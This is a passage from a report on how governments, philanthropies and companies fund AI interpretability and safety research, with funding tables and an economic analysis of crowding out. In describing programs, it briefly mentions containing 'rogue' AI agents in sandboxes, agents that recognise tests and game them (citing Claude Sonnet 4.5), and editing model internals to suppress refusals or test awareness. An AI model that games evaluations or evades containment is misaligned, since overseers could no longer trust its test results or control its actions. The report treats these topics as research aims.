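| AI Forge, 2026 | Military and intelligence staff | Operator error, attackers, unreliable agents | Cloud access, with no promise of internals |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | AI developers, safety researchers | Models with goals nobody gave them | Money for text interfaces |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | People who rely on or monitor a model | Deception | Credits for text interfaces |
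| Anthropic | Its own testers, some customers | Deception, power-seeking, misuse | Full access to its own models |
| Google DeepMind | Its own safety researchers | Deception, harmful behavior in use | Full access to its own models |

The intended user affects what counts as success. A tester at AISI may have weeks to study one model and colleagues who can interpret activations, while an operator may have only minutes and no training in interpreting them. A method that satisfies the tester could therefore be useless to the operator until someone converts its output into a simple warning.

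No outside funder, public or private, has promised grantees access to the internals of a closed model. Governments have more influence over AI companies than other outside funders do, but this has so far made little visible difference to academics.

The second table compares the terms of the five most recent outside programs. Companies don't appear in it because their researchers are employees.

| Program | Who may apply | Size and length | Planned time to a decision | Openness of results |
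|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety program, 2023 | Universities, on a professor's behalf | Up to $800,000 over 3 years, or $1.5 million over 4 | About 6 months | A public summary |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Universities, nonprofits and companies, including foreign ones | £50,000 to £1 million, usually 6 to 24 months | 10 weeks after the deadline | Depends on the funder and project |
| AI Forge, 2026 | US universities and military academies | Up to $1.5 million in the first round, 12 months | Not published | Permissive open-source license |
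| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Researchers, including graduate students, and organizations | $50,000 to $5 million, usually 6 to 24 months for one project | About 4 months, including writing time | No publication rule in the call |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Individuals, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in any country | $300,000 to $1 million, 1 to 3 years | Summer, after a May 26 deadline | Reports to the funder, with papers expected |

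AI Forge, the defense program, has the strictest rule on openness and is also the most restrictive about who can lead a project. A graduate student from abroad could apply directly to Open Philanthropy for computing funds but could not lead an AI Forge project. According to GovSignals, each project's lead investigator must also spend at least 20% of their working time on it, which makes it hard for a famous professor to lead in name only.

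Foundation and federal grant totals aren't directly comparable, because Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both cap indirect costs at 10%. Indirect costs are what a university charges for buildings and administration. If the cap is 10% of direct costs, about $909,000 of a $1 million foundation grant goes to the project. At an assumed federal rate of 50%, about $667,000 would. The foundation grant therefore provides over a third more money for research, although the university has to cover the rest of its indirect costs from other sources.

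### Are governments slow and cautious?

NSF's safety program fits this description well, with its six-month reviews and its demand for precise definitions of safety.

The Alignment Project planned to decide within ten weeks of its deadline. Applicants to Open Philanthropy first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy recommended that those it invited submit a full proposal within six weeks, and it aimed to decide about two months after that. An applicant who used all six weeks would therefore wait about four months from expression of interest to decision.

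Both funders probably fell behind these plans. AISI announced its winners three months after the planned date, while Open Philanthropy dropped its July deadline for full proposals and kept considering them into August and September. Payment also came later than the decisions, because AISI paid most grantees in arrears and Open Philanthropy's grants depended on a legal check first. Still, the British government tried to be as fast as a foundation.

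It also took some intellectual risks, such as paying economists to work on alignment. Schmidt Sciences was more demanding in one respect, because it required interpretability researchers to aim to beat simpler methods. But it said it would welcome negative results showing that simpler methods consistently work better.

### Do they prefer explanations to mechanisms?

DARPA's Explainable AI program, with its thousands of user tests, is the best example of a government program that focused on users. The European Commission's competition on explainable and robust AI had a similar focus.

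Belinkov's grant and AISI's agenda are clear exceptions. AI Forge is in between, because DARPA wants knowledge of mechanisms in a form that operators can use.

Philanthropists and companies also care about more than models' internal mechanisms. Schmidt Sciences would pay for a dashboard that shows users how truthful a model is being. Anthropic wants to sell explanations to customers, and Google DeepMind's team now accepts a partial understanding of a model if that is enough to solve a problem. In 2017, a mechanistic researcher and an explainability researcher would have needed different funders. By 2026, they could reasonably apply to some of the same ones if they could both show that their methods worked.

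### Do they put national security ahead of loss of control?

AI Forge, a defense program, seems to put a high priority on resisting attackers, since it devotes a whole research area to the problem. Open Philanthropy had nearly the opposite preference. In the section of its *TAIS RFP* (2025) on inputs that make models misbehave, it expressed more interest in "safety" (what goes wrong when nobody is trying to cause harm) than in "security" (what an adversary can make a model do).

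But loss of control is plainly one of DARPA's concerns, even if it isn't the reason AI Forge exists. One of the program's challenges on AI control is to build a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI agent can do. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's. It gives the example of an AI scientist that goes "rogue" and has to be kept from causing physical or digital harm. Another challenge addresses agents that learn to recognize tests and game them, the same problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

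Of the public programs, the Alignment Project fits the claim least, because it is mainly about keeping advanced AI under human control. But UK AISI is also interested in national security. One problem on the project's list concerns models from which developers have removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may still refuse some questions about chemical or biological weapons, so testers can't tell how much it knows. UK AISI asks whether researchers could suppress the remaining refusals by editing the model's internals.

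An experiment like this helps with both dangers, because a tool that turns off refusals for a weapons test is closely related to one that turns off test awareness. Governments and foundations can therefore want the same research for different reasons, and they sometimes fund it together. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists a 2026 funding call of about $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British agency ARIA and two other funders. The call covers the risk from large numbers of interacting AI agents, not interpretability, but it shows that governments, philanthropists and companies can agree on a danger.

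### What experts thought $10 million would buy

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which kinds of work on AI reliability and security deserve more money. They divided the field into 105 topics and invited 515 people, most of whom had written relevant papers. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one topic. About half were academics, and only one gave a government as their main employer.

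Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average ratings to rank the 76 topics with enough answers. The table gives the results for interpretability and closely related topics.

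| Topic | Rank | Importance | Progress from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Changing how developers train models, to make them easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Transparency | 29 | 4.13 | 3.63 |
| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
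| Developmental interpretability (how internals form during training) | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Every topic scored above the neutral 3 for progress, but only one, validating and applying methods, reached 4 ("agree"). The experts' agreement with one another was also some of the strongest in the survey on that topic, and some of the weakest on feature and circuit analysis, the closest match to the Dallas experiment. The experts therefore seem to have shared Nanda's later view that researchers should test interpretability on real problems, and to have disagreed about the value of cataloging a model's parts.

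These rankings are fragile because only three to eight people rated each interpretability topic. If one of the six people who judged progress on feature and circuit analysis had answered two points higher, that topic would have risen about eight places. Respondents also chose which topics to rate, so most of the people who rated interpretability probably work on it. The survey records opinions about what $10 million would do, which are weaker evidence than the results of actual grants of that size.

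The two-year limit also makes slow research harder to fund. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that a deep understanding of models probably requires larger programs lasting several years. Governments have offered few of these. AI Forge's projects last one year, while Yao's grant lasts five years but pays for very few people. The National Deep Inference Fabric's award comes closest among current awards, but it pays for a shared service rather than a research team.

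Some public programs fund research that these experts had low expectations for. The first goal of China's plan for explainable AI is mostly mathematical, and the theoretical foundations of deep learning ranked 68th. NSF's safety program drew heavily on control theory, which ranked 72nd. By contrast, monitoring AI agents ranked fourth and finding hidden abilities ranked sixth, and both are close to the aims of AI Forge and AISI. The comparison is a little unfair to NSF because the survey was mainly about language models, and too few people rated robot safety to give it a score.

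### Can companies bend the field?

Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish selectively and have financial conflicts of interest. If a company builds a lie detector that works on a small model but fails on its best-selling one, it has a good reason to publish only the first result. Academics who see only that result might then spend years improving a method the company has already abandoned, and a government might rely on it.

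Companies can also influence the field openly. Anthropic's early results with sparse autoencoders drew in many other researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind that said its own progress in 2024 was slower than it should have been. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders without good evidence will follow the most visible laboratories and overlook better work elsewhere. Public funding doesn't automatically correct this. Eight AI companies helped choose AI Forge's challenges, so any bias in what they find interesting could carry over into the government's program.

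Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge the counterargument that companies' resources have done a great deal to advance the field. Their review had authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities and nonprofits. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 required access to the internals of an unreleased model, which no grant could have bought. Companies also sometimes disclose their failures. Google DeepMind's team published an unflattering account of its own work, and one reader thanked Nanda for it because "most people pivot quietly".

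Both arguments are right, but in practice outsiders can check only some of what companies publish. Zahedi and colleagues could repeat Anthropic's Dallas experiment on an open model. But a university group can't check the 8% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless Anthropic lets it edit that model's activations. AISI has priority access to leading models, so it may be better placed to ask for that access.

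## Does public money add to philanthropy or replace it?

Governments and philanthropists now ask for some of the same interpretability research, so a public grant may pay for work that a foundation would have funded anyway. Economists who study charities have often found that government grants replace much private giving, while those who study university research mostly find that federal funding attracts a little more money from other sources. In AI safety, philanthropic spending has grown so fast since 2024 that any effect of public money would be too small to see in the totals.

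### What one more public dollar adds

Call public spending on a field G and philanthropic spending g. The crowding-out rate is

c = −dg/dG

Here dg/dG is the change in philanthropic spending when public spending rises by a dollar. If donors withdraw 30 cents, dg/dG is −0.3 and c is 0.3. The field gains the public dollar and loses c, so each extra public dollar adds 1 − c. For a new government grant of $1 million, this gives:

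| c | What philanthropists do | What the field gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withdraw $1 million | Nothing |
| 0.3 | Withdraw $300,000 | $700,000 |
| 0 | Change nothing | $1 million |
| −0.2 | Add $200,000 | $1.2 million |

The value of c depends on what counts as the field. Suppose a foundation stops funding an interpretability lab that has won a government grant, and gives the money to a group working on containing dangerous AI agents. Then c is 1 for interpretability but 0 for AI safety as a whole. The foundation may see no loss, while an interpretability researcher would.

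### Why a donor might withdraw

*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) begins with a donor who cares only about how much money they have left for themselves and how much the charity has to spend. This donor doesn't mind whether the charity's money comes from a gift or from taxes. If the government taxes the donor $1 and passes it to the charity, the donor gives $1 less, so c is 1.

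A foundation's position is slightly different because it pays little or none of the cost of a government grant. Suppose a foundation would put 10 cents of any extra dollar into interpretability and the rest into other causes. A public grant of $1 million for interpretability then affects its plans in the same way as $1 million of extra income. The foundation moves $900,000 of its own money from interpretability to other causes, so total spending on interpretability rises by $100,000 and c is 0.9. This is possible only if the foundation was already giving at least $900,000 to interpretability.

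*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the "warm glow" of giving as other reasons people donate. A government grant can't supply a donor's warm glow, so a donor who wants it reduces their giving by less than the amount of the grant. A foundation might similarly value its relationship with a lab, or its influence over what the lab studies.

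Coefficient Giving is probably closer to the donor who cares only about the total, since it looks for causes that other funders neglect. *Why Do People Give?*, by Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, gives another reason to expect crowding out in a small field. In its experiment, people cut their gifts more in response to an increase in others' giving when others had been giving little than when they had been giving a lot, and warm glow was weak. But the participants were individuals, and a foundation with a professional staff may behave differently.

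A donor's response to public funding also depends on what limits its spending. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking names staff time as the main constraint. If a public grant spares a program officer from investigating one lab, the officer can investigate another. Public money would then displace little philanthropic spending on AI safety as a whole, but it could still displace spending on interpretability, since the other lab might not work on it.

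### When money outruns researchers

Even if no donor withdraws, a dollar of public money may buy less research than it seems to. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes to salaries, and that higher pay increases the number of scientists only slightly. A good part of any increase in government spending therefore goes to higher wages.

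Suppose a field has 200 researchers who cost $250,000 each, or $50 million in all, and a government adds $5 million. At $250,000 each, the new money would hire 20 more people. If nobody else has the skills, employers bid against each other until the same 200 people cost $275,000 each, and the field gets no more research. If half of the new money goes to higher pay, the field gains about ten people.

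Goolsbee used US wage data and found the effect especially strong for scientists in defense-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also raise costs for employers who receive no government money, so public spending can crowd out private research even if no funder decides to withdraw.

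Interpretability is likely to have this problem in the short run because few people have the experience to lead a team. But a good programmer can start useful experiments on a small open-weight model much sooner than someone can train as a physicist, which takes many years. Grants that train students should therefore be less subject to Goolsbee's effect than one-year awards that need experienced staff immediately.

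Philanthropic money can push up pay too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment through mathematical theory and experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms". The nonprofit's founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and others from the team that ran the Alignment Project.

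This is closer to philanthropy crowding out public work than the reverse. Irving and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly funders can spend money, and that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. They also don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. The departures may help explain why AISI no longer expects to hold a second round in 2026, but AISI has not said so.

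### Government grants to charities

It is difficult to measure how much public money displaces private giving because the same event can affect both. After an earthquake, donors and governments both give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if government grants attract donations. Abigail Payne corrected for this in an early study of US nonprofits and found that private giving fell by about 50 cents for each dollar of government money.

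Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities over time and estimated crowding out at about 75%, meaning that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. About 70% of that loss, or 53 cents, occurred because charities that won grants put less effort into fundraising, rather than because donors reacted to the grants themselves.

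In *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, Andreoni and Payne found crowding out of close to 100%, and again much of it came from reduced fundraising. People who gave directly to a charity did not reduce their gifts, but other charities did. For interpretability, this matters more than how individual donors behave, because a foundation is much more like another charity than like an individual donor.

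A British study points the other way. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined more than 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for large National Lottery grants. A panel scored every application and then met to choose the winners, so some charities won while others with similar scores did not. The researchers compared how the two groups' incomes changed after the decision. A grant raised a charity's total income for years, and there were signs that it attracted other money. This was clearest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year.

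Andreoni suggests that a grant can serve as evidence of quality. A foundation that can't judge a small charity may trust a panel that has read its application. The lottery's grants also tended to fund new, well-defined activities, so other donors still had a reason to fund a charity's existing work.

The fundraising result applies fairly well to interpretability, since a professor who has just won five years of public money may send fewer grant applications to foundations. The lottery result is a reasonable guide to how a government grant might affect a new interpretability nonprofit that few donors have heard of.

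The percentages are a poor guide to interpretability funding because they are averages over thousands of charities, each with its own donors. When one foundation supplies much of a field's money, c depends on a few program officers' decisions and could be far from any average.

### Federal money at universities

The closest evidence on research funding comes from *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016). They used an NSF survey that breaks down universities' research spending by field and funder. Their data covered 3,460 units, each roughly one department, at 266 US universities from 2010 to 2014. To reduce the influence of factors that affect both federal and other funding, they looked at changes within each department and used earlier years' funding to predict later funding.

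When federal funding for a department rose by 1%, nonprofit funding rose by 0.411%, industry funding by 0.468%, and state and local funding by 0.217%. Out of every $100 in the survey, the federal government supplied $63 and nonprofits between $5 and $6. A 1% rise in federal money is therefore 63 cents, and a 0.411% rise in nonprofit money is a little over 2 cents. On these averages, an extra federal dollar goes with about 4 cents of extra nonprofit money, which is very slight crowding in (c is about −0.04).

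For mathematics and computer science, where most interpretability researchers work, Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect overall. They did find one in the departments with the most research money, where a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit funding. They call this more than a one-to-one return, which is misleading because it again compares percentages rather than dollars. The federal government supplies 74% of the money in these subjects. If nonprofits supply 5%, each additional federal dollar is associated with about 7 cents of nonprofit funding.

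The three researchers don't claim to have shown that federal money causes the increase. A department that hires a star professor may win more money from every source. Their results also failed a standard check on the statistical method, and they attribute the failure to the check's weakness with models as complex as theirs. One of the three worked at NSF, although they have published their data and code.

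An earlier study, *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, by Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, found a larger effect. An extra federal dollar brought in 33 cents from all other sources, and the effect was stronger at lower-ranked universities and those that had received less money before. This fits the idea that federal grants reassure other funders about universities they don't know well. Later work by the same researchers covered the years after Congress finished doubling the medical research budget, when the effect partly reversed. At research-intensive universities, other money then tended to replace federal money.

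The federal government paid for most of the research in Lanahan's survey, so nonprofits could build on publicly funded laboratories and salaries. In AI safety, by contrast, philanthropists began funding research before the government did and now spend far more than it does. The best-known interpretability labs are also often at strong universities, where other funders rely less on a federal grant as a sign of quality.

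### What happens when public money falls

The formula also applies to funding cuts. If c is 0.3 and a government cuts $1 million, philanthropists replace $300,000. The American cuts of 2025 and 2026 are therefore a rough test of it.

Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* reports on a survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, in which nearly 80% of respondents were changing their grantmaking, or considering it, because of shifts in federal funding. That suggests some crowding out, at least for science in general. But the figure includes funders who were only considering a change, and a funder could change its grants without giving any more money.

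Foundations couldn't have replaced most of the science funding that the White House proposed to cut in its 2026 budget. The proposal would have taken $30.5 billion from four science agencies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, though Congress rejected the cut to NSF's budget. Foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15% of the money for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023. Outside science, too, NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn't Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows* reported that foundations often couldn't make up for nonprofits' losses.

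Researchers also changed where they applied. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas at Austin, still competes for NSF grants but increasingly approaches companies and foundations. The charities that stopped fundraising once they had won a grant did the reverse. If many computer scientists follow Stone, foundations may give more to computing without deciding to replace federal money.

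### How much philanthropists spend

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2024 range from about $11 million to $168 million, mainly because they count different things. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, counted only technical alignment and oversight. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post from October 2024, sorts the foundation's grants mostly by their names and acknowledges errors. The own figure of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) adds security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and supporting organizations. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) give figures for later years.

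| Source | What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Technical AI safety, without evaluations | $10.8 million (projected) | | |
| Transformer | Technical alignment and oversight | $12 million | | |
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Technical AI safety, with evaluations | $28 million (by October) | | |
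| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (expected) |
| MATS | Grants by the technical AI safety team | | Over $150 million | |
| Manifund | All AI safety grants | | $409 million | $1 billion (expected) |

Spending grew about sixfold in two years on Coefficient Giving's own definition, the only one that covers all three years. Comparing the $12 million with the $1 billion would suggest an increase of more than 80 times. The smaller figures for 2024 may also be too low. Manifund warns that the foundation's public database, the source for the forum post, leaves out some large recent grants, including the $160 million for Resolution.

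None of these figures is a total for interpretability, but individual grants give some idea of scale. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. The money covered research, course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentoring program. That is about $370,000 a year, nearly three times what Ziyu Yao gets from NSF for work on code models.

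If between a tenth and a third of its technical team's 2025 grants went to interpretability, the largest philanthropic funder spent roughly $15 million to $50 million on it that year. Among public programs, NDIF averages $2.25 million a year, AI Forge might put $2.5 million to $5 million a year into interpretability, and the Alignment Project perhaps $2 million to $3 million. Together, these programs total about $7 million to $10 million a year, excluding ordinary grants from NSF, Europe and China. Both ranges rest on guesses, but philanthropists probably spend more on interpretability than governments do.

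The totals can't show whether public money displaced any philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is due to rise by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If it had withdrawn a dollar for every public dollar that went to interpretability, its 2026 total would be only about 1% lower.

The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. The forum post shows Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding evaluations, falling from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and then to the projected $10.8 million. NSF's safety program and NDIF both started in 2023 or 2024, but they spent far less than the $51 million drop, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for one of them, so they probably didn't crowd out its grants. Rapid progress in AI gave governments and philanthropists the same reason to spend more, so the rise since 2024 may not be crowding in.

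Coefficient Giving is also becoming less dominant. It made about 72% of the 2025 grants by the funders that Manifund lists and expects to make about 54% of those in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears twice and several of the 2026 figures are forecasts. Some of the money Coefficient Giving directs now comes from donors other than Good Ventures, more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If one donor drops a lab because it received a public grant, the lab has a better chance of finding another donor when there are more of them.

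### One laboratory's funders

The work of David Bau, who directs NDIF, shows how public and philanthropic money can follow each other. DARPA's Explainable AI teams explored GAN dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2019. In 2022, Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by editing its parameters.

Open Philanthropy supported Bau in April 2022 and later gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. In May 2024, NSF announced its award for NDIF, which was worth eight times as much per year as that grant but was meant to serve many labs.

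In the acknowledgements of their NNsight paper, from later in 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit NSF with supporting the software and the service, and philanthropists with supporting eight of the twenty authors.

Philanthropists began funding a line of research that a defense agency had already supported, and NSF later funded it too. By 2024, public and private funders were paying for different parts of the same project. This is some evidence that neither kind of funder avoids a lab because the other already supports it.

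It is weaker evidence about c. An acknowledgement names a funder, but usually not the amount or which experiment the money paid for. Open Philanthropy may also have promised its support before NSF announced the award, in which case its name on the paper doesn't show that it chose to keep funding the work afterwards. A renewal after May 2024 would be better evidence, and a renewal for less money would suggest partial crowding out.

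Bau's lab is also unusually successful. A less famous lab might have won an NSF grant, lost its foundation money and published little without anyone tracing its history.

### What funders say about their own plans

A clear statement from a funder that public money had changed its plans would be more informative than an acknowledgement. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving explained that it was spending much more on AI mainly because powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had expected and because a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. It did not mention government programs, which suggests that public money had little influence on its overall budget, although individual program officers may still take government grants into account.

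Coefficient Giving is funding organizations now, ahead of an expected wave of new donors, because organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. A donor who cared only about the total might instead hold back and let the newcomers pay. Coefficient Giving might also keep giving alongside a big public program if it thought the field was too small to use the money, or it might leave the work to the government.

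Companies have added money to the Alignment Project, a public fund. The British government had already selected projects when OpenAI joined, so OpenAI could contribute without running its own program. The public money probably drew in private money, an effect called crowding in, unless OpenAI would otherwise have funded the same researchers directly.

### What philanthropists should pay for

The case that public money replaces philanthropy is strongest for established labs. Public reviewers and foundation officers both look for researchers with a good record, so they often choose the same people. Open Philanthropy supported both Bau and Yonatan Belinkov before they received large public grants. If it would otherwise have kept funding the same work, those grants freed its money for something else. When experienced researchers are scarce, a lab may also be unable to use both a public and a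 philanthropic grant well.

The case that public and private money add to each other is stronger for large shared projects. Andreoni explains why, using a fundraising campaign for a new building. Suppose a computing facility costs $9 million and five foundations would each give $2 million if they were sure it would open. None wants to go first, because $2 million alone buys nothing, so the facility may never open. A government grant of $5 million removes most of that risk, and two foundations can then supply the rest. NSF paid for all of NDIF's agreement, which left no gap for foundations to fill, but the service does make their grants to individual researchers more productive.

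Many people in science think philanthropy should fund ideas early and government should fund them later. Cynthia Friend, the president of the Kavli Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies can best "de-risk" ideas, since researchers need a proof of principle before they can win federal money. Belinkov, who was funded first by Open Philanthropy and later by the European Research Council, fits this pattern. But URA, an association of research universities, reported that the model in which "philanthropy seeds, government scales" is under growing strain (URA 2026). In AI safety, the roles have partly reversed, and the grant to Resolution alone is about twice what DARPA spent on the whole Explainable AI program.

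Another view is that philanthropists should pay for what public rules exclude, such as projects led by foreign researchers or labs that miss out because their university can submit only one proposal. Philanthropists can also move faster than public agencies. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. A foundation that funds only work the government can't support has nothing to withdraw when public spending rises, so public money should replace almost none of its giving.

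This rule works well when two projects are equally promising, but poorly when one is strong and the other weak. An excellent project may be eligible for public money and still be turned down, as most applicants to the Alignment Project were. The rules for public funding can also change within a year, while a new organization needs support for several years. A foundation would do better to ask whether a particular lab is likely to get public money, and how soon.

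AISI could measure c for its own grants by copying the lottery study and comparing the teams that barely won funding with the shortlisted teams that barely missed it. If the unsuccessful teams later raised much more from philanthropists than the winners did, AISI's money largely replaced philanthropy. The result would be imprecise because so few teams are near the cutoff, but it would come from the relevant field, and AISI would need to do little more than send out a questionnaire.
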